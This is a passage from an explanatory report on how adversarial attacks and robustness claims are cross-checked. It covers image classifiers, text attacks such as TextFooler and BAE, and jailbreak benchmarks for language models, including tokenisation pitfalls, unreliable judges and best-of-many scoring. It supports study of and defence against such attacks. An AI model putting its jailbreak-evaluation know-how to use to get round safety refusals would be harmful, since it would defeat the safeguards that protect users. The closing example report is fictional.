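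Four attacks that had already broken their defences also failed the test. A low score therefore means an attack could be stronger, not that the adversarial examples it found are invalid. The test needs changes for models whose last layer isn't linear, and the evaluator has to tune the test's difficulty.

### Is a standard suite enough for ordinary models?

Most of the failures above involve unusual defences. One might object that adversarial training doesn't hide gradients, so a standard suite should be enough for models that rely on it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes this case for AutoAttack, arguing that its mix of attacks, including one without gradients, makes inflated results unlikely. AutoAttack is the accepted test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 robust models on four leaderboards of RobustBench, a public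 benchmark that uses it.

Recent evidence mostly supports the objection. Liu and colleagues developed SDM, a gradient attack that first lowers the probability of the correct class and then raises that of the strongest wrong one. They replaced APGD with SDM in AutoAttack and tested both suites on eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The new suite's success rate was higher on all eight, but only by 0.25 to 0.54 points (0.41 on average). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack with a different objective that gives the same robustness estimate as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies are only about half a point above the leaderboard's.

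These results support using a varied suite of attacks rather than a single attack, however carefully coded. On Liu and colleagues' eight models, APGD alone had a success rate 1.4 to 5.9 points lower than the original AutoAttack. The gap can be wider after fast adversarial training, which uses a single-step attack to save time. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), models trained this way kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

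It's also hard to know in advance whether a model is ordinary. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models with identical settings and different random seeds, and some had unintended masked gradients.

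| Robust accuracy | Regular model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD with DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Li and colleagues called a model unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square. Ten-step PGD ranks the unstable model above the regular one, although the unstable model has about half the accuracy under AutoAttack. Two toolboxes running PGD would therefore have agreed on the wrong order. With the original settings, seven of ten training runs produced unstable models. None did after they doubled the weight on robustness, so the problem depends strongly on the training settings.

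AutoAttack did expose the unstable model, but mainly because of Square, which uses random search, a weak way to attack most adversarially trained models. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that Square's success rate fell from 79.04% on an undefended model to 16.06% on an adversarially trained one. If the gradient attacks are failing and Square is producing most of the successful attacks, true robust accuracy may be well below the 10.4% that AutoAttack measured.

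*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. The suite supplies the varied attacks they asked for, but they also asked for adaptive attacks, and AutoAttack's settings are fixed. If a model is adversarially trained, the gradient attacks beat Square, and more steps don't change the result, then that result is probably within about a point of what current attacks can achieve. If Square beats the gradient attacks by several points, the evaluator needs to design an adaptive attack, even if the training method is standard.

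## Does cross-checking work for text classifiers and language models?

Cross-checks have found coding errors in attacks on text, but two toolboxes with identical search code can disagree because they use different similarity tests or different judges. Anyone can measure how far an altered image is from the original, but text has no such measure. Changing "good" to "bad" alters as many words as changing "good" to "fine", but only the first change reverses the meaning. A language model also reads text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and some token sequences change when converted to text and back. When a model writes an answer instead of choosing a class, someone also has to decide whether the answer counts as a success.

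### Similarity tests instead of ε

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts can always be told apart. They define an adversarial text as one that fools the model and meets a chosen set of constraints. These may require it to keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling or look unaltered to a reader. Attacks enforce such constraints with automatic tests, whose thresholds limit how much the text can change, as ε does for images.

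Morris and colleagues' main example is TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the altered text kept its meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. They didn't change the search, but the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model trained here as a classifier, fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets.

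Thresholds can also reverse a ranking. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler's constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 texts. GeneticAttack's search also made more than 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler's might still have the higher success rate if both were limited to the same number.

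### The missing π in TextFooler

The comparison was possible because the same group had rewritten both attacks in one toolbox. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes 16 reimplemented attacks, each built from a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. Researchers can replace one part and keep the others fixed.

Comments in the toolbox's code record where the original attacks depart from their papers. TextFooler converts two passages into vectors and measures the angle θ between them. Angular similarity is normally

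$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

but TextAttack's developers found that the original code omits the division by π. With a threshold of 0.5, the original code accepts angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The standard formula with the same threshold would accept angles up to 90 degrees. TextAttack uses the standard formula and raises the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841, which restores the 29-degree limit. A developer who corrected the formula and left the threshold at 0.5 would get a much more permissive attack.

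The developers also found that TextFooler's paper gives a minimum similarity of 0.7 for each replaced word, while its code appears to use 0.5. This error has the opposite effect, because a clean-room version written from the paper would reject replacements that the original accepts.

Morris and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the missing π on its own, but they did test the effect of removing other checks from the strict version of TextFooler. Removing the sentence-similarity check raised the success rate by 18 to 31 percentage points, and removing the word-similarity check raised it by 42 to 73. Removing the grammar checker added less than two points. The effect of π would also depend on text length, because TextAttack skips the sentence check for passages shorter than 15 words.

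BAE, a later attack based on TextFooler's code, inherited the mistake. TextAttack's developers converted BAE's threshold of 0.8 in the same way and got 0.936, but their code compares that number with the cosine of the angle instead of the angular similarity. If BAE's original code works as the TextAttack developers' comments describe, three versions of BAE's similarity test each have a different limit.

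| Version of BAE | Test | Largest angle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Cosine of at least 0.8 | 37° |
| Original code | 1 − θ of at least 0.8 | 11° |
| TextAttack | Cosine of at least 0.936 | 21° |

TextAttack is also stricter because it compares each new text with the original text, as BAE's author suggested by email. The original BAE code compares each new text with the version just before it, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

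### Reported and reimplemented success rates

Morris and colleagues also compared their success rates with published ones. The table shows some results for BERT and for LSTMs, an older kind of network. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and AG News contains news articles.

| Attack | Model and dataset | Published | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
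| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| PSO | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

Some of the gaps have known causes. TextAttack's GeneticAttack uses stricter language checks, and its PSO has more synonyms to choose from. Morris and colleagues attribute BAE's higher success on LSTMs to differences in how the models were trained. The looser similarity limit may have contributed to BAE's 13-point gap on BERT, which the training differences don't explain.

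This is weaker evidence than a proper cross-check, because TextAttack's developers attacked models they had trained themselves instead of those in the original papers. They also used only 100 reviews for IMDB. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a second toolbox, OpenAttack, with 15 attacks, so researchers could run two independent versions of an attack on one model.

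Two implementations of an attack can have similar success rates but change different shares of the words. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 95.5% of inputs in its paper and 96.3% in TextAttack, but it changed an average of 18.5% of the words in the paper and 7.2% in TextAttack. PSO's share also fell by nearly half on that dataset. This may be because TextAttack counts the words in both sentences of a pair, although TextFooler edits only one.

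### Impossible token sequences

Converting text to tokens can introduce errors before the text reaches the model. Morris and colleagues note that many text attacks discard the original text after splitting it up, and can then turn "aren't" into "aren'too". The problem is harder to notice with language models. Some attacks search directly over token sequences, but a user of a hosted model can usually submit only text. Suppose a tokeniser has separate tokens for "cat", "s" and "cats", and always converts the text "cats" into the single token. No text can then produce "cat" followed by "s", so an attack that relies on that pair is outside the threat model, much like an image with a pixel value above 1.

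Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) found that existing toolboxes check for this incompletely. Older code converts only the attacker's part of the prompt to text and back, so it misses tokens that merge with the surrounding text. Beyer and colleagues' toolbox, *AdversariaLLM*, tests whether attacks can make language models answer harmful requests that they should refuse. It converts the whole conversation at once.

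They tested both checks on 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs of one attack. The old check rejected 54.7% and the new one 56.4%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which they round to 2%. The new check rejected additional candidates in 94% of runs, which is compatible with the small overall difference because 1.7% of a run's 250 candidates is about four. An affected run contained at least one impossible candidate that the old check had missed, but its final result wasn't necessarily wrong. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the old check were impossible.

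The new check, together with other corrections to spaces and end-of-turn markers, raised measured success by "up to 28%" on some models. Beyer and colleagues don't separate the effects of the individual corrections or specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. A 40% success rate would rise to 68% in the first case and about 51% in the second.

Rejecting token sequences that no text would produce can raise an attack's success rate, because it lets the search choose a prompt that still works as text. If an evaluator feeds an impossible sequence straight into the model, the attack can get credit for a success that no user could reproduce. If the evaluator converts the sequence to text first, the model receives a different sequence, and the attack may fail. The coding error of not rejecting these sequences can therefore make a model look weaker or stronger, depending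 on how the evaluator tests the final prompt.

### Chat templates and batches

A chat template adds markers to show which parts of a conversation come from the user, the model and the developer's instructions. Like normalisation in an image classifier, it determines what the model receives. Beyer and colleagues found wrong end-of-turn markers, wrong limits on text length and templates that differed from the model developers' own. Some templates insert the current date, so the same evaluation can give different results on different days. *AdversariaLLM* saves the complete token sequence that each model receives. Comparing these sequences is a good first step when two toolboxes disagree.

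Batching can also change the output. To process prompts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. This often changes the answer even when the model always picks the most probable next token, though it shouldn't. When Llama 3.1 8B generated 256-token answers with the standard software, only 19% of those generated in batches matched those generated one at a time. With Beyer and colleagues' code, 71% matched.

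Those percentages apply to one model, and the paper's other results on batching don't fit them. If 71% of answers matched for all 256 tokens, the average matching stretch would be at least 182 tokens, but a table in the paper gives 52.85. The two results must come from different tests, or one is wrong. In the table, the new code did better than the standard software on five of six models but worse on Phi-3 mini, where its average matching stretch was 45.6 tokens, compared with 54.5 for the standard software. Beyer and colleagues don't report how often the differences turned a refusal into a harmful answer, so the effect on success rates is unknown.

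### When another model judges success

Judging whether an attack on a language model succeeded requires interpreting the model's answer, whereas an image classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small language models with 50 harmful requests. They judged the answers in three ways. The first counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the second used a trained classifier, and the third used the language model Qwen3-30B with scoring rules from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table shows success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model.

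| Judge | Attack using less common languages | DeepInception | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% | 37.3% | 26.8% |

The attack using less common languages ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers the attack drew from one model, and 31 only translated the request into English, without refusing or helping with it. DeepInception's results show that the classifier isn't always more lenient than Qwen3-30B. The procedures also differed in how they chose among several answers to one request, so the gaps don't come only from how the judges rated answers.

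A judge's own code can contain errors too. StrongREJECT rates an answer's specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores

$$\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. They report that the thesis describing their experiments left the rescaling out of its equation. If a developer averaged the raw ratings, every answer that wasn't a refusal would score at least 1 and count as a success.

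Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the expected measured success rate as

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true rate, $T$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $F$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 50% for both models. If the judge has $T$ = 0.90 and $F$ = 0.30 on one model's answers, it reports 60%. If it has $T$ = 0.76 and $F$ = 0.16 on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, and the models are equally safe, but they appear to differ by 14 points.

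False positives also make the per-example worst case less reliable. A recheck can confirm each success on images, but when a fallible judge decides what counts as a success, each extra answer adds another chance of a false success. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten failed answers about 40% of the time.

### What reruns have found

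Some published comparisons count successes differently for different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older attack. The new method counted as successful if the best of 392 answers passed, while the older attack was judged on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers.

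The original study credited its gain partly to the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, sampling 49 answers per request at each setting. In their plotted results, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with randomness. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from scoring each request by its best answer.

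In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the rebuilt attacks matched published success rates closely on average, but for three attacks, Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of the original papers' human judges. The new rates for those three were within six points of the published ones, but an error in the code and a difference between judges could have offset each other. Fang and colleagues also compared each rebuilt attack with its published result on only one model, so a close match may not hold on others.

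An AI agent assigned to repair the attack with the largest shortfall found that the attack's main logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect that the shortfall came from differences in message formatting and limits on answer length. Comparing the attack code alone would not have revealed these differences.

### Agreement between judges

JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, contains 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the published ones. This makes it easier to use the same judge across papers, but the judge may still be wrong.

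*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers produced with *AdversariaLLM*'s attack code. One judge had already marked all the answers as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. It gives the average accuracy of four other judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both little better than guessing.

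That accuracy shouldn't be applied to all answers, because the sample contained only answers that the first judge had flagged and left out the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. The false positives still matter because evaluators count flagged answers as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false positives.

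Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. Independent judges wouldn't fail together so often, so a majority vote among these judges has the same weakness as agreement between toolboxes that share a bug.

A cross-check of attacks on language models needs people to label a sample of the saved answers, including some that the judge rejected. Evaluators should draw a separate sample for each implementation, because one may produce more answers that mislead the judge than another.

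## What must a robustness claim include so that others can check it?

To check a robustness claim, other researchers need to try a better attack on the same model within the same limits. Carlini could do this with Sabre because its developers had published their code, although he had to train one of the models himself.

### The 2019 guidelines

The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 ask developers for the following items, among others.

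| Item | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Precise threat model | Changes that exceed ε, or a defence that works only if the attacker doesn't know about it |
| Source code | Mistakes that the paper doesn't mention, such as Sabre's wrapper |
| Exact trained weights | An accuracy that belongs to a different model |
| One-line script that runs the full defence on an input | An attack that skipped part of the defence, or wrong preprocessing |
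| All attack settings | Too few steps, or a badly chosen step size |
| Per-example worst-case results | Separate averages that hide how many images at least one attack broke |

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if they can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't discover it by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, the kind of attacker DEEPSEC's developers assumed.

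Source code matters because a conference paper is often too short to describe every detail of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who tested a group of defences in 2018, spent five times as long reimplementing them as evaluating them. Developers usually write evaluation code to process many images quickly, so the guidelines also recommend a simple script that classifies a single input. Anyone can use it to test whether a saved adversarial example fools the model.

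Attack settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, so developers should list the values and explain how they chose them. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones.

Per-example results prevent a common kind of inconclusive comparison. Suppose defence A has 60% accuracy under attack X and 45% under attack Y, while defence B has 40% and 55%. Each defence looks better under one attack. Per-example results also show the share of images that each defence classifies correctly under both attacks. If that share is 43% for A and 36% for B, A has the better result, provided the threat model is the same for both.

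Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow their checklist mechanically. They say its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including the one from Mądry's group, did not. A developer could publish the code, weights and settings for a PGD attack on k-winners-take-all and still report an accuracy that is far too high, although publishing them would make the problem easier for others to find. The list also reflects the mistakes that were common in February 2019, which Carlini and colleagues expected to change.

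### What a toolbox comparison adds

The 2019 checklist recommends an installation guide with all dependencies, but a cross-check needs more detail about the attack code. Defaults can change between releases, as the starting point of Foolbox's PGD did, so a report should give each toolbox's name and version, list every setting and mark the defaults that the evaluator changed. It should also identify who wrote each implementation of the attack and whether one toolbox calls the other's code.

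To interpret a gap between toolboxes, readers also need the random seeds, the number of runs, and the counts of forward and backward passes.

Saved adversarial examples are especially useful because readers can check them without running the attack, using only the model, the original images and a few lines of code to measure each change. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since altered copies of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 123 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. However, saved examples confirm only that the attack succeeded on those images, and can't show that the model is robust on the others.

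The report should also include a comparison of each reimplemented attack with its original code, since Cinà and colleagues found that libraries often include reimplementations that nobody has checked this way. Comparing the first step and the final loss on a few dozen images is enough to catch many errors. If the original code no longer runs, the report should say so.

### RobustBench as a working standard

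In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) describe a public leaderboard of image classifiers that makes some of these requests conditions of entry. They accept a classifier only if it meets three technical conditions:

- Its input gradients are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop to classify an input.

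Models that break these rules often need a specially designed attack, which is hard to standardise. The rules exclude DiffPure, for example, because its purification is random. Croce and colleagues chose reliable results over a leaderboard open to every defence, and they acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard. So a defence's absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it is weak.

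Developers must also have a public paper and share the trained weights with the organisers, who can then check the result. The weights don't have to be public, but other researchers can't check the result without them. In 2021, the organisers also accepted temporary entries without weights if the developers had run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers marked these entries as unverified and could remove them if the developers never sent the weights.

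The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. AutoAttack's four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, so the final accuracy is a per-example worst case. The log doesn't show how many images each attack would have broken alone.

The RobustBench documentation includes an example of such a log, in which Croce and colleagues attack 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of these, and APGD with the DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27, leaving 52.0% accuracy. DLR isn't necessarily the weaker loss, because it wasn't tried on the 19 images that cross-entropy had already broken. Foolbox's PGD left 58.0% accuracy on the same 50 images, a difference of only three images.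 The model's official accuracy under the full AutoAttack, a stronger attack, is 59.53%. This is probably higher than 52.0% because the sample is small, as an accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of about seven points.

AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack, its gradient-free component, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached (more than 20 images out of 10,000). Croce and colleagues added the warning after retesting the k-winners-take-all model. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the model's accuracy to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack. In 2021, the model was the only leaderboard entry that the organisers had marked as potentially unreliable. The warning can't detect a defence that defeats both Square and the gradient attacks.

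Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a form on GitHub. If the attack gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the organisers add the figure to the leaderboard, which has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation. This fits the 2019 guidelines' advice on citing earlier work, which is to quote 80% if a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%.

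RobustBench records describe the model in more detail than the attack run. The sample record in the documentation includes the architecture, ε, whether the developers used extra training data, the accuracy they reported (58%) and AutoAttack's result (53.42%). It has no field for the AutoAttack version, the random seed or saved adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues warn that even without an attack, accuracy on ImageNet images can vary slightly with the version of packages such as torchvision, which handles image data. In 2022, they removed an unnecessary resizing step from a test on naturally corrupted images, and the order of the top two models changed.

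The three technical conditions still apply in version 1.1.1 of the package, but the project seems to have had little recent activity. The newest models in its ℓ∞ tables come from 2024 papers. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page dates the last code change to about March 2025, but its data are from about August 2025 and would miss later changes. Developers can still run the standard test themselves, but their models may not be listed promptly.

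### What Auto-ART automates

In *Auto-ART*, released in April 2026, Talluri rated the reproducibility of nine works on robustness testing. Four, including AutoAttack, RobustBench and DiffBreak, were rated fully reproducible, three mostly reproducible and two partly reproducible. The ratings depend on what the developers released, and Talluri doesn't report rerunning the experiments. Nine prominent works also don't represent the whole field well, since the developers of AutoAdvExBench couldn't run most of the published defence code they tried.

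Talluri's software automates an evaluation from start to finish. It screens the model for masked gradients, attacks it under several norms, tests defences, relates the results to laws and standards, writes a report and gives a pass or fail against chosen thresholds. One screening measure needs no attack. It compares the average distance between classes, $d_b$, with the average distance within a class, $d_w$, in the layer before the model's output:

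$$\frac{d_b-d_w}{d_b}.$$

Distances of 10 and 3 give 0.7, and Talluri treats anything above that as a sign of high robustness.

The test for masked gradients measures the average length of the input gradient and warns if that length exceeds 0.1. Alone, it would miss the overconfident models described earlier, whose gradients round to zero. Talluri combines it with two other signals and reports that the system detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

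Recording the exact identifier of each model makes misattributed results easier to catch. Talluri reports that the class-distance score ranks ten RobustBench models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, but three of the ten AutoAttack accuracies belong to other models. For instance, the paper lists a network from Pang and colleagues at 71.07%, which is RobustBench's figure for a network from Peng and colleagues. RobustBench lists the Pang network at 63.35%. The claimed thirtyfold speed-up is also doubtful, because it assumes that AutoAttack takes 360 seconds, while the paper's timing table gives 1,080 to 5,420 seconds, depending on the model.

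Talluri lists more than 346 automated tests of Auto-ART but no comparison of its attacks with their original code. It can make an evaluation easier to repeat, but users still need to cross-check the attacks.

### Research norms and formal requirements

The 2019 guidelines and RobustBench's entry rules are research norms. Developers who ignore them break no law, though they may face criticism or lose a place on the leaderboard. Conference reviews, technical standards and legislation are more formal, but none of those described here requires developers to use an independent implementation of an attack.

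At some security conferences, including USENIX Security, authors can submit their code and data for artifact evaluation. Reviewers award badges for publicly available material, working code and results they can reproduce. They normally run the authors' own code, so they may reproduce the result of a faulty attack. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a "Results Replicated" badge for papers whose main results another team has obtained without the authors' code. This badge comes closest to rewarding an independent implementation, but it is optional.

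ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods and, according to Talluri, went to ballot as a draft standard in February 2026. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers Dioptra, free software for testing models against attacks and recording the results. Its use is voluntary. Some of its example attacks call ART, so comparing their results with ART's would not be an independent cross-check. NIST also publishes a classification of attacks and guidance on AI risk, but Talluri notes that neither prescribes a specific evaluation method.

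Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law and requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats but, as Talluri points out, doesn't specify how to test for them. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date Talluri gives, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

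### An example report

This one-page report describes a fictional evaluation of an adversarially trained image classifier, so its results are not evidence about the toolboxes it names.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Robust accuracy is at most 46.5% on the test images below |
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted; ℓ∞, ε = 8/255; pixel values from 0 to 1; attacker knows the weights and preprocessing |
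| Model | ResNet-18, deterministic, with normalisation inside the model; weights in `model_v2.pt`, with a public checksum |
| Script | `python classify.py image.npy` prints the label and logits |
| Test images | First 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images; 862 correct before the attack (86.2%) |
| Software | Foolbox 3.3.4 and Torchattacks 3.5.1, with separately written PGD code; AutoAttack from its inventors; all package versions in `environment.txt` |
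| PGD settings | Cross-entropy loss, true labels, random start, 100 steps of 1/255, batches of 100 |
| Changed defaults | Foolbox: 40 steps of ε/30. Torchattacks: 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Returned point | Both toolboxes return the last point; a wrapper also saved any earlier success |
| Seeds | 0 to 4 for each toolbox; 5 to 9 for a second set of Foolbox runs |
| Queries | 201 passes per image and run: 200 for the search and one to check the last point |
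| PGD results | 492 images robust under Foolbox, 490 under Torchattacks and 485 under both |
| Disagreement | The toolboxes differ on 12 images; the two sets of Foolbox runs differ on 11 |
| Original code | On 20 images with the same starting points, the first steps match those of the Mądry group's code, and the final losses differ by less than 0.1% |
| Basic checks | Doubling the number of PGD steps breaks no further images; accuracy is 0% at ε = 64/255 |
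| AutoAttack | 468 images robust; Square breaks none that the gradient attacks missed; PGD breaks one of the 468 |
| Adaptive attack | PGD with the logit-difference loss, 500 steps towards each wrong class; breaks two more images |
| Worst case | 465 of 1,000 images survive every attack (46.5%); 95% sampling margin of ±3.1 points, which doesn't allow for stronger attacks |
| Saved examples | 32-bit images for all 397 successes; a separate script confirms the wrong labels, ε and pixel range |
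| Known limits | One norm and one ε; no certified lower bound; no outside team has attacked the model |
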